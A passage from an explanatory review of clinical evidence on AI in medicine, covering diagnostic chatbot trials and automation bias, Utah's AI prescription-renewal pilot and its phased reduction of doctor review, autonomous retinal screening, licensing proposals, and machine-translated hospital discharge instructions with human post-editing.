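| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | Diagnosis, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | Management, 5 vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4 with standing instructions | Diagnosis, 6 vignettes | 75% | 85% or 82% | 87% |

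Doctors with AI scored higher than doctors alone in every row, though the difference was not always significant. They never scored higher than the AI alone, so on these tasks a doctor who always copied the AI's answer would have done at least as well as one who tried to improve on it.

### When the chatbot is wrong

Doctors who copy a chatbot's answers also copy its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that measured how well doctors resist such mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

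Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set of advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when they had sound advice and 76.1% when they had the flawed set.

These averages understate the harm where the advice was wrong, because half the vignettes had no planted errors. If all six vignettes were equally hard and the errors affected only the vignettes they were in, the doctors found the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, which is their catch rate. Doctors who had sound advice still got 9.5% of diagnoses wrong, which is roughly their false override rate. At these rates, giving the doctor the final say improves accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 87% of the time. This is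 a crude estimate from 22 doctors in each group, some of whom may never have looked at the advice. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

The format of the advice can matter as much as training. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases, using a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

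Only the step-by-step format clearly helped, raising accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. Radiologists who saw it accepted more than 90% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses and about 30% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses accepted the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors are less likely to think of other diagnoses when they see a list of named options, whereas they can check written reasoning.

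This kind of change can raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate. But the evidence is thin, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format and seven in the list format. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

### A newer model and real emergency records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem in steps before answering. *Science* published the study in April 2026, but the models date from late 2024 and OpenAI has since replaced them. An early version called o1-preview had a median score of 97% on the six vignettes from the first Goh trial. Its lead over doctors was larger on five management vignettes, where it scored 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources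 and 41% for doctors using GPT-4.

Vignettes are tidier than hospital records, so Brodeur and colleagues also tested the o1 model and two experienced doctors on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the doctors each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often the model's lists and each doctor's lists contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

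| Point in the stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when staff first assess urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information. At that point, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients, and the doctors for 42 and 38. By the time patients were admitted, it led the better doctor by only two patients. Two doctors are a small sample, and the graders often gave the same list different scores.

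The task was also narrower than emergency medicine. When patients arrive, staff mainly have to decide who needs treatment at once and where each patient should go, which they can often do without knowing the exact disease. The press release claimed that the AI outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, but the AI had only provided second opinions. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the release too optimistic in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions they most need to rule out.

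Both o1 and the two doctors worked only from text. The doctors who treated these patients could also see how ill they looked, and the study didn't measure what that added. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians routinely use sounds and images, which their study left out.

### What a written case leaves out

Before a vignette is written, somebody has already chosen which questions to ask, examined the patient, and decided which findings to record. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, who worked on both the first Goh trial and the *Science* study, says that the models are good at combining information a doctor has collected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation. He thinks they are poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice, or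 phoning other people for information.

In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues had members of the public discuss a medical scenario with a chatbot. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in the vast majority of cases. But people who used the same chatbots were less likely to identify a relevant condition than people who used their normal sources. Some conversations went wrong because people left out important details, and others because people overlooked the right answer when the chatbot gave it.

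Trained actors give better information. In one of the studies listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, actors played patients in 159 scenarios over text chat. A Google model ranked the right diagnosis first in 78% of them, compared with 66% for 20 primary care doctors, although the doctors were not used to diagnosing by text. Other researchers have tested whether AI can choose which information to collect. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reported in October on a peer-reviewed study, also a simulation, in which Microsoft's system was more accurate than generalist doctors and chose tests with lower estimated costs.

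Treatment also depends on the patient's preferences. A doctor writing in CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* points out that several options are often reasonable after a diagnosis, and the doctor has to work out which is best for that person. For example, two 68-year-old men with the same early prostate cancer could sensibly make different choices if one fears the side effects of surgery more than the cancer. The management vignettes used a scoring system that 25 experts had agreed on, so o1-preview's 89% measures how closely its plans matched expert opinion, not whether a patient would have wanted them.

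### Studies with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could take a history from real patients. Between April and November 2025, patients at a Boston clinic discussed their symptoms by text, up to five days before an appointment, with AMIE, a Google system that ran on Gemini 2.5. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it. The patient's own clinician received a transcript that included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

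The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Eight weeks later, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients and at the top for 55. Doctors who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally. They rated the plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

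These results show that AMIE can collect a useful history, but they are weaker evidence about its accuracy. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so that diagnosis often depended on the judgement of a clinician who had been able to read AMIE's list. This could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE's list may also have improved the clinicians' own diagnoses, which would make AMIE look worse in comparison with them. The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE. It also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer and had to speak English.

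A much larger trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to use electronic records with or without help from a language model. The officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

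According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the AI improved the quality of clinicians' decisions and notes but did not significantly change how patients fared. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reports a treatment failure rate of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. There were about 200 failures in the trial, too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician decides, so better decisions may also have little effect within two weeks.

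The clinicians in Kenya kept full responsibility for every patient, and AMIE's patients all went on to see a clinician. A chatbot alone often beats a doctor with a chatbot on written cases, but neither of these studies tested one alone on patients, so there is little direct support for proposals to remove physicians from some decisions. Rodman prefers a more modest use, in which the software looks for signs that a doctor is going wrong and raises an alert before the error happens. A trial of this would need to count both the diagnoses that the alerts corrected and the correct diagnoses that doctors abandoned because of them.

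## Medical decisions made without a clinician

Clinicians remained responsible for real patients in the chatbot trials, but two American programmes give clinicians a smaller role. Since 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has allowed software to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions, and the state plans to phase out doctors' involvement in individual cases.

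Both programmes give the software a narrow question with few possible answers, limit which patients or drugs it can handle, and send the cases it can't clear to a person.

### Retinal screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens a person's sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. A system called IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary family practice do the screening:

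1. A member of staff with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each retina.
2. The software checks their quality and asks for new ones if they are too poor.
3. It looks for signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into one result.
4. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, it tells the practice to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it advises another screening in 12 months.

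This is a stronger form of triage than in the MASAI breast screening trial, where a radiologist still read every scan. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, but the software's decision is final for the people it clears. The FDA limited the software to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. People who already have symptoms such as persistent loss of vision should go straight to a specialist.

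Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software referred 173 of them (87%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). So 25 of the 581 people it cleared, or about 4%, should have seen a specialist. The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether screening saved their sight.

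The company accepts liability for the software's errors when a practice uses it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. A family doctor who cannot read retinal images cannot check the result, so holding that doctor responsible for it would make little sense. Payment rules are still changing. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a proposal to move retinal AI and other clinical software to a new Medicare payment track in 2027.

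### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The service began in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it in January. Federal law also restricts who can prescribe, but KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

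The agreement covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.

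If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the AI passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review. Medical Economics (2026) reported that each renewal costs $4 and that patients whose requests the AI does not approve get a free video visit with a doctor.

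The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah's AI prescription refill pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described a doctor approving every renewal. So far, Utah has tested AI advice, with a doctor deciding each case. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

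### Whether a renewal is a narrow question

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that a doctor uses each refill to adjust doses and look for side effects or new drug interactions, and that without these checks patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

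The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor reviewed every refill in phase one. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't answer the board's concern about the later phases.

In May, the office argued more broadly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve them from a queue, and pharmacists in most states can issue an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so for some patients the alternative to the AI may be going without the drug.

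A dispensing record does not include blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital's note that a patient should stop a drug. The office concedes that this information matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, partly because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

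Other parts of the memorandum undercut this reasoning. It mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes requiring recent blood tests for two drugs on the original list, the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and removing a third, the heart drug flecainide. Whether a patient should continue taking drugs like these is a narrow question only if the AI can see the test results that a doctor would want.

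### Results of the first five months

According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, therefore, doctors would have disagreed with about 6 renewals and considered about 9 escalations overly cautious.

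Doctronic prefers a higher figure, 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors approved the renewal. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. But second doctors did not recheck renewals that the first had accepted, so this procedure could only raise the rate of agreement.

How Utah counts agreement between an AI and doctors could decide when a pilot moves to the next phase. In October 2026, the state announced three more pilots. In one of them, an AI from the company Nolla Health can write first-time prescriptions for acne creams. Holland & Knight report that the AI must agree with the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases before it can advance, and must never miss a reason to stop and call a doctor. Under a similar rule, Doctronic would fail if its agreement were counted as 91% and pass if it were counted as 97%.

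The reviewers' agreement with the AI also doesn't show that it was accurate. They were Doctronic's own doctors and could see what the AI recommended, so automation bias may have made them more likely to agree. A better test would have independent doctors decide some of the cases without seeing the AI's answer. The state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. That would save doctors' time, but with a looser threshold, the AI might also approve some of the cases it was right to escalate.

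The evidence on safety is thin. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one had a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases.

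### Liability for a bad renewal

Utah agreed not to discipline Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions, or its doctors merely for being the named prescribers. The agreement leaves patients free to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and at $4 per renewal the limit would usually be $200.

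In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the pilot's limit on renewals. Malpractice insurance alone would not solve the problem, because an insurer pays only what the company owes. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's newer refill pilot has clearer liability provisions.

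### The argument that doctors would make the AI worse

Utah treats a doctor's review as the safe starting point. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, disputes this. Its authors, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argue in three steps:

1. AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
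2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. A doctor who stays to correct the AI's errors is therefore likely to make care worse.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, two of the JAMA article's authors, have a financial interest in medical AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. A follow-up essay on Khosla Ventures' website discloses that Vinod Khosla has also backed a young company, co-founded by his son, that offers primary care from AI assistants under doctors' supervision, the arrangement that the JAMA article expects to fall behind.

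The evidence for the first step comes mostly from simulated or past cases, often with the doctors at a disadvantage. Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but those doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports a fairer comparison on 311 emergency cases taken from hospital records. The AI diagnosed 87.8% correctly and the doctors 78.1%. The AI requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the doctors only 38.3%. The paper also describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real consultations, in which their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

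One of the studies that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, a 2023 trial, did involve real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that gain may come from more frequent adjustments rather than better judgement. Like retinal screening, this was a narrow task with a measurable answer, so the result is weak evidence that AI could manage a patient with several illnesses. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that doctors still equalled or beat AI in a few recent studies.

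The second step depends on what "consistently better" means. If the AI is right in every case where the doctor is right, the doctor can only do harm by overriding it. But an AI can be better on average and still make mistakes that a doctor would not. People in the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed had the chance to correct such mistakes, but on average their overrides did slightly more harm than good.

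The article cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person made results worse when the AI alone was better than the person alone. The size of the difference varied widely in the four chatbot trials, where the AI alone scored between less than one point and 16 points higher than doctors using it.

The article gives two reasons why doctors add so little. Experts often distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, which raises the false override rate, and deskilling could gradually lower the catch rate. Better AI makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer errors to catch. This is a good argument against letting doctors freely override a very accurate system, but a weaker one against asking them to handle only the cases that are difficult for the system, as the retinal screening and Utah programmes do.

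### Replies from medicine

Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians* by drawing on medicine's experience with quality improvement. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, and have found that better scores don't always make patients healthier. Many studies of medical AI also measure processes. He cites the Kenyan trial, where better notes and treatment plans did not reduce treatment failure.

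That is a strong objection to the claim that AI alone already gives better care, but it doesn't show that doctors should keep the final say, because that trial did not test AI alone. By the same standard, keeping doctors in charge would require evidence that their review improves patients' health. Ranji asks for real-world comparisons of outcomes, safety and patients' experience before AI replaces clinicians.

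The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, objects to treating care as a set of tasks. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that the association's new framework describes human connection, clinical judgement and oversight of technology as lasting responsibilities of a doctor. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, said he did not think performing a diagnostic test was "the practice of medicine".

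This reply does not dispute that AI could do particular tasks better. A patient could have retinal screening without a doctor and still see one for everything else. The reply matters more when a clinic divides a patient's care into many such tasks. If separate systems renew a patient's drugs, choose tests and adjust insulin, someone still has to notice when the treatments conflict or the patient wants something different. The association's members also have a financial interest in keeping this work.

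### Licensing and the control that remains

In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing scheme for autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about where medicine is heading. Wachter expects doctors with AI to provide the best care, and care from AI alone to become what he calls medicine's "economy class". But whichever of them is right, a state needs a way to decide which AI systems may work alone.

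Licensing would mean regulating AI more like doctors. The FDA normally authorises a device for a stated use, which suits retinal screening software because it has a single task. A chatbot can respond to almost any complaint, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months. A doctor, by contrast, trains under supervision before practising alone, and a licensing board can later restrict or withdraw the licence. Axios reports that in an August discussion paper, the FDA also considered assessing generative AI in a similar way to doctors.

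Utah's agreements already work somewhat like a provisional licence. They limit what the AI can do, require a supervised period and monthly reports, and let the state end the pilot at any time. A full licensing scheme would also have to specify whether a licence stays valid after a major update to the model, and who compensates a patient the AI harms.

Once nobody reviews every renewal, people still control the drug list, the rules for escalation and whether the program continues. Patients and pharmacists can object to a particular renewal, though a patient may not know that anything is wrong. Doctors otherwise see a random sample, which is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 renewals in a month are dangerous, a 10% sample would contain one of them on average but would have about a 35% chance of containing none. With a 5% sample, that chance rises to about 60%.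 Doctors could find more of the dangerous renewals with the same number of reviews if they checked blood thinners more often than vitamins, which are also on Utah's list.

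## Hospital translation with a machine draft and a human reviewer

Utah intends to stop having a doctor review every prescription that its AI renews, whereas federal rules require a person to check machine translations of important texts in American hospitals. The machine drafts the translation and a person corrects it, so any mistake the reviewer misses reaches the patient.

The texts that hospitals translate include discharge instructions, which tell patients or parents which medicines to give, how to care for a wound and when to call a doctor. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to census estimates. A machine can translate discharge instructions in seconds. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) note in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* that hospitals can sometimes get a professional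 translation within 90 to 120 minutes but more often wait several days. The family has usually gone home by then.

### The federal review rule

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One of the regulations under it is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (45 CFR 92.201). A hospital that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any of these applies:

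- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

National Law Review's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* points out that many hospital documents meet at least one of the three conditions. Discharge instructions for a child on several medicines would probably meet all three.

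The rule was still in force in July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the same set of regulations. LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* reports that the other prohibitions on discrimination remain in force.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains its reading of the rule in a letter from its Office for Civil Rights, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). A qualified translator must have shown that they can write and understand both languages, know the specialised vocabulary, and translate without changing, omitting or adding anything. An employee who merely says they are bilingual does not qualify. In an emergency, staff can use an unreviewed translation if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. Where the rule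 doesn't require a review, HHS advises hospitals to warn patients that the text may contain errors.

While drafting the 2024 regulations, HHS declined a proposal to require review of all machine translation. Under the rule, whether a text needs review depends only on what it contains and how much is at stake. The rule does not distinguish between Spanish and Somali, or between good and poor translation programs, and it does not specify how the translator should carry out the review.

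### Machine and professional translation in four languages

Martos and colleagues tested how much the target language matters. They had a machine and professional translators each translate 34 discharge instructions into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Seattle Children's Hospital had given the instructions to families in 2023 and 2024.

The machine drafts came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a program designed only for translation. The hospital's language staff preferred its output in a small preliminary test, and its IT staff worried that a large language model might invent content. The researchers also tried to improve the program with the hospital's own translated documents, including 1,917 in Spanish and 216 in Chinese. This improved only the Vietnamese translations, and Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali.

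The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words each. Professional translators who had not worked on the texts scored each section from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (whether the text was accurate and complete), meaning, and the severity of any errors. They were not told whether a machine or a person had translated it. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

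| Language | Meaning score, machine | Meaning score, professional | Sections with a clinically impactful error, machine | Sections with a clinically impactful error, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.46 | 4.54 | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) |
| Vietnamese | 3.45 | 4.03 | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.31 | 4.26 | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) |
| Somali | 2.31 | 4.28 | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) |

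The machine's Spanish translations read less smoothly than the professionals' but had no more clinically impactful errors. Almost every section of its Somali translations contained such an error. The scorers may sometimes have recognised the machine's style, which could have lowered its scores, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in Somali. Each language had its own two scorers, so comparing the machine with the professionals in the same language is more reliable than comparing results across languages.

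Professional translators' error rates are also high. When whole instructions are counted instead of sections, 20 of the 34 professional Chinese translations and 4 of the 34 professional Spanish ones contained at least one clinically impactful error. The machine's Spanish translations had such errors in 8 of the 34. The difference between the machine and the professionals in Spanish was not statistically significant, but 34 texts are too few to rule out a real one. A fair test of machine drafts therefore has to allow for errors in professional translations.

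Other results look better for machines, partly because researchers count errors by sentence. The review article *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences into Spanish and Chinese without an error that could affect understanding or care. But if each sentence has a 10% chance of such an error, and the errors are independent, a section of four sentences has about a 34% chance of containing at least one. Patients have to follow the whole page, so a hospital should look at errors per instruction.

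The same study found lower accuracy in Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. Russian has many speakers and a lot of text online, so a hospital can't assume that a program works well in every widely spoken language.

### One wrong word in a feeding instruction

Some of the errors in the Seattle study were easy to miss. The family of a child with a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, had to check before each feed that the tube was in the right place. In the translation of this instruction, "nasogastric tube" became "test tube".

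The rest of the sentence was correct and grammatical. But a parent who relied on it would be told to check an object they do not have, and might reasonably ignore the instruction. Without that safety check, a feeding tube that has slipped into the airway can go unnoticed, and the next feed can go into the child's lungs. The error received the worst possible severity score.

A reviewer who reads only the translation might still stop at "test tube", because the phrase is odd in a text about feeding. Another error left no such clue, because the translation was fluent and true. The original instruction was for a child's "yellow zone", the warning stage in the kind of plan doctors write for asthma. The translation kept the statement that the child does not feel well, but left out that the child needs to take rescue and controller medicines to avoid getting worse.

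Only someone who compares the translation with the English line by line can reliably find an omission like this. A hospital could comply with the wording of the federal rule by having a qualified translator read only the finished translation, but that review would miss some of the most dangerous errors.

Martos and colleagues do not specify whether the machine or a professional made these mistakes. They also found that translators could not always judge how much an error mattered. When a scorer was unsure how an error would affect care, two paediatricians decided. A hospital's reviewer might also need a clinician to explain what an instruction is for.

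### How much a reviewer has to catch

The Seattle figures can be used to estimate how good a reviewer would have to be. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the faulty sections and introduces a serious error into 3% of the sound ones, the same rates as the doctor in the mole example.

In Spanish, this reviewer would repair 5 of the 148 sections and spoil about 4, a net gain of about one. In Somali, the reviewer would repair 68 sections and spoil fewer than one, but 68 faulty sections would remain, compared with 19 if the hospital had used a professional translator from the start. Review therefore helps most where the machine is worst, but the result there can still be far worse than a translation made without the machine.

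To match professional translation, a reviewer who never introduced errors would have to correct these shares of the machine's faulty sections:

- none in Spanish
- 62% in Chinese
- 67% in Vietnamese
- 86% in Somali

Matching professional translators is a low standard for Spanish, since a translation can meet it and still have serious errors in 7% of sections. A careful reviewer who caught most of these errors and introduced few would produce a better translation than either the machine or the usual professional service. The Seattle study didn't test how well people correct machine drafts, so it leaves open whether this is realistic.

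### Post-editing in six languages

Translators use the term "post-editing" for correcting a machine's draft. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Brewster, Tse and colleagues compared it with machine translation alone and human translation alone. They chose 20 passages, averaging about 75 words, from discharge instructions that doctors had written at a children's hospital. ChatGPT-4o translated each passage into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish, using a short prompt like one a busy clinician might write.

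A commercial translation service then produced two more versions. One linguist corrected the ChatGPT draft, and a different linguist translated the English from scratch. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, six to eight for each language, rated all three versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| Language | Overall quality of ChatGPT-4o alone, compared with professional | Overall quality after post-editing, compared with professional | Minutes to translate from scratch | Minutes to post-edit | Time saved |
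|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 18.0 | 3.5 | 81% |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 13.0 | 11.2 | 14% |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 13.5 | 7.5 | 44% |
| Simplified Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 18.8 | 7.4 | 61% |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 21.0 | 3.9 | 81% |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 16.5 | 9.0 | 45% |

On average, post-editing took 7.1 minutes per passage and translation from scratch took 16.8. Evaluators preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4% of the time. Somali was the only language in which they chose the professional version more often, and the difference was slight.

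The largest documented benefit of review was in Armenian. Evaluators rated the overall quality of ChatGPT's drafts at 2.4, professional translations written from scratch at 3.6, and the post-edited drafts at 3.9. But post-editing saved less than two minutes, presumably because so much of the draft needed changing, and the saving was not statistically significant.

These results are more favourable to human correction than those of the chatbot trials, in which doctors with AI never scored higher than the AI alone. In Armenian, the post-edited text scored higher than both the machine translation and the professional one, which is complementarity. Evaluators also rated the post-edited Bengali and Spanish above the professional versions. A likely reason is that a bilingual editor can check the draft against the English original, whereas a doctor reading a chatbot's diagnosis has no original to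 compare it with.

The Somali result is harder to interpret. ChatGPT's Somali drafts were among the worst in the study, yet the editor spent only 3.9 minutes on each, compared with 9 minutes for the much better Spanish drafts. Linguists rated the post-edited Somali below the professional translation for adequacy and fluency, but similar for meaning and overall quality. The editor may have worked fast, but automation bias could also explain the result, with the editor accepting too much of a weak draft. If so, part of the 81% time saving came from checking less and should not count as a benefit.

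The study has other limits. Evaluators of the same language agreed only moderately, except in Armenian, where agreement was good. Brewster and colleagues rated the severity of errors on a scale but did not count serious ones, so we can't tell whether the Somali editor reached the 86% correction rate needed, based on the Seattle figures. Twenty short passages would contain few examples of a rare but dangerous mistake. Brewster and colleagues also made many comparisons without a statistical correction, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

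### What the time saving is worth

The median instruction in the Seattle study had 243 words, about three times the length of a passage in the Boston-led study. If time rises in proportion to length, a professional would need about 55 minutes to translate it, and an editor would need about 23 minutes to edit a machine draft. A translation department could then handle more than twice as many texts with the same staff.

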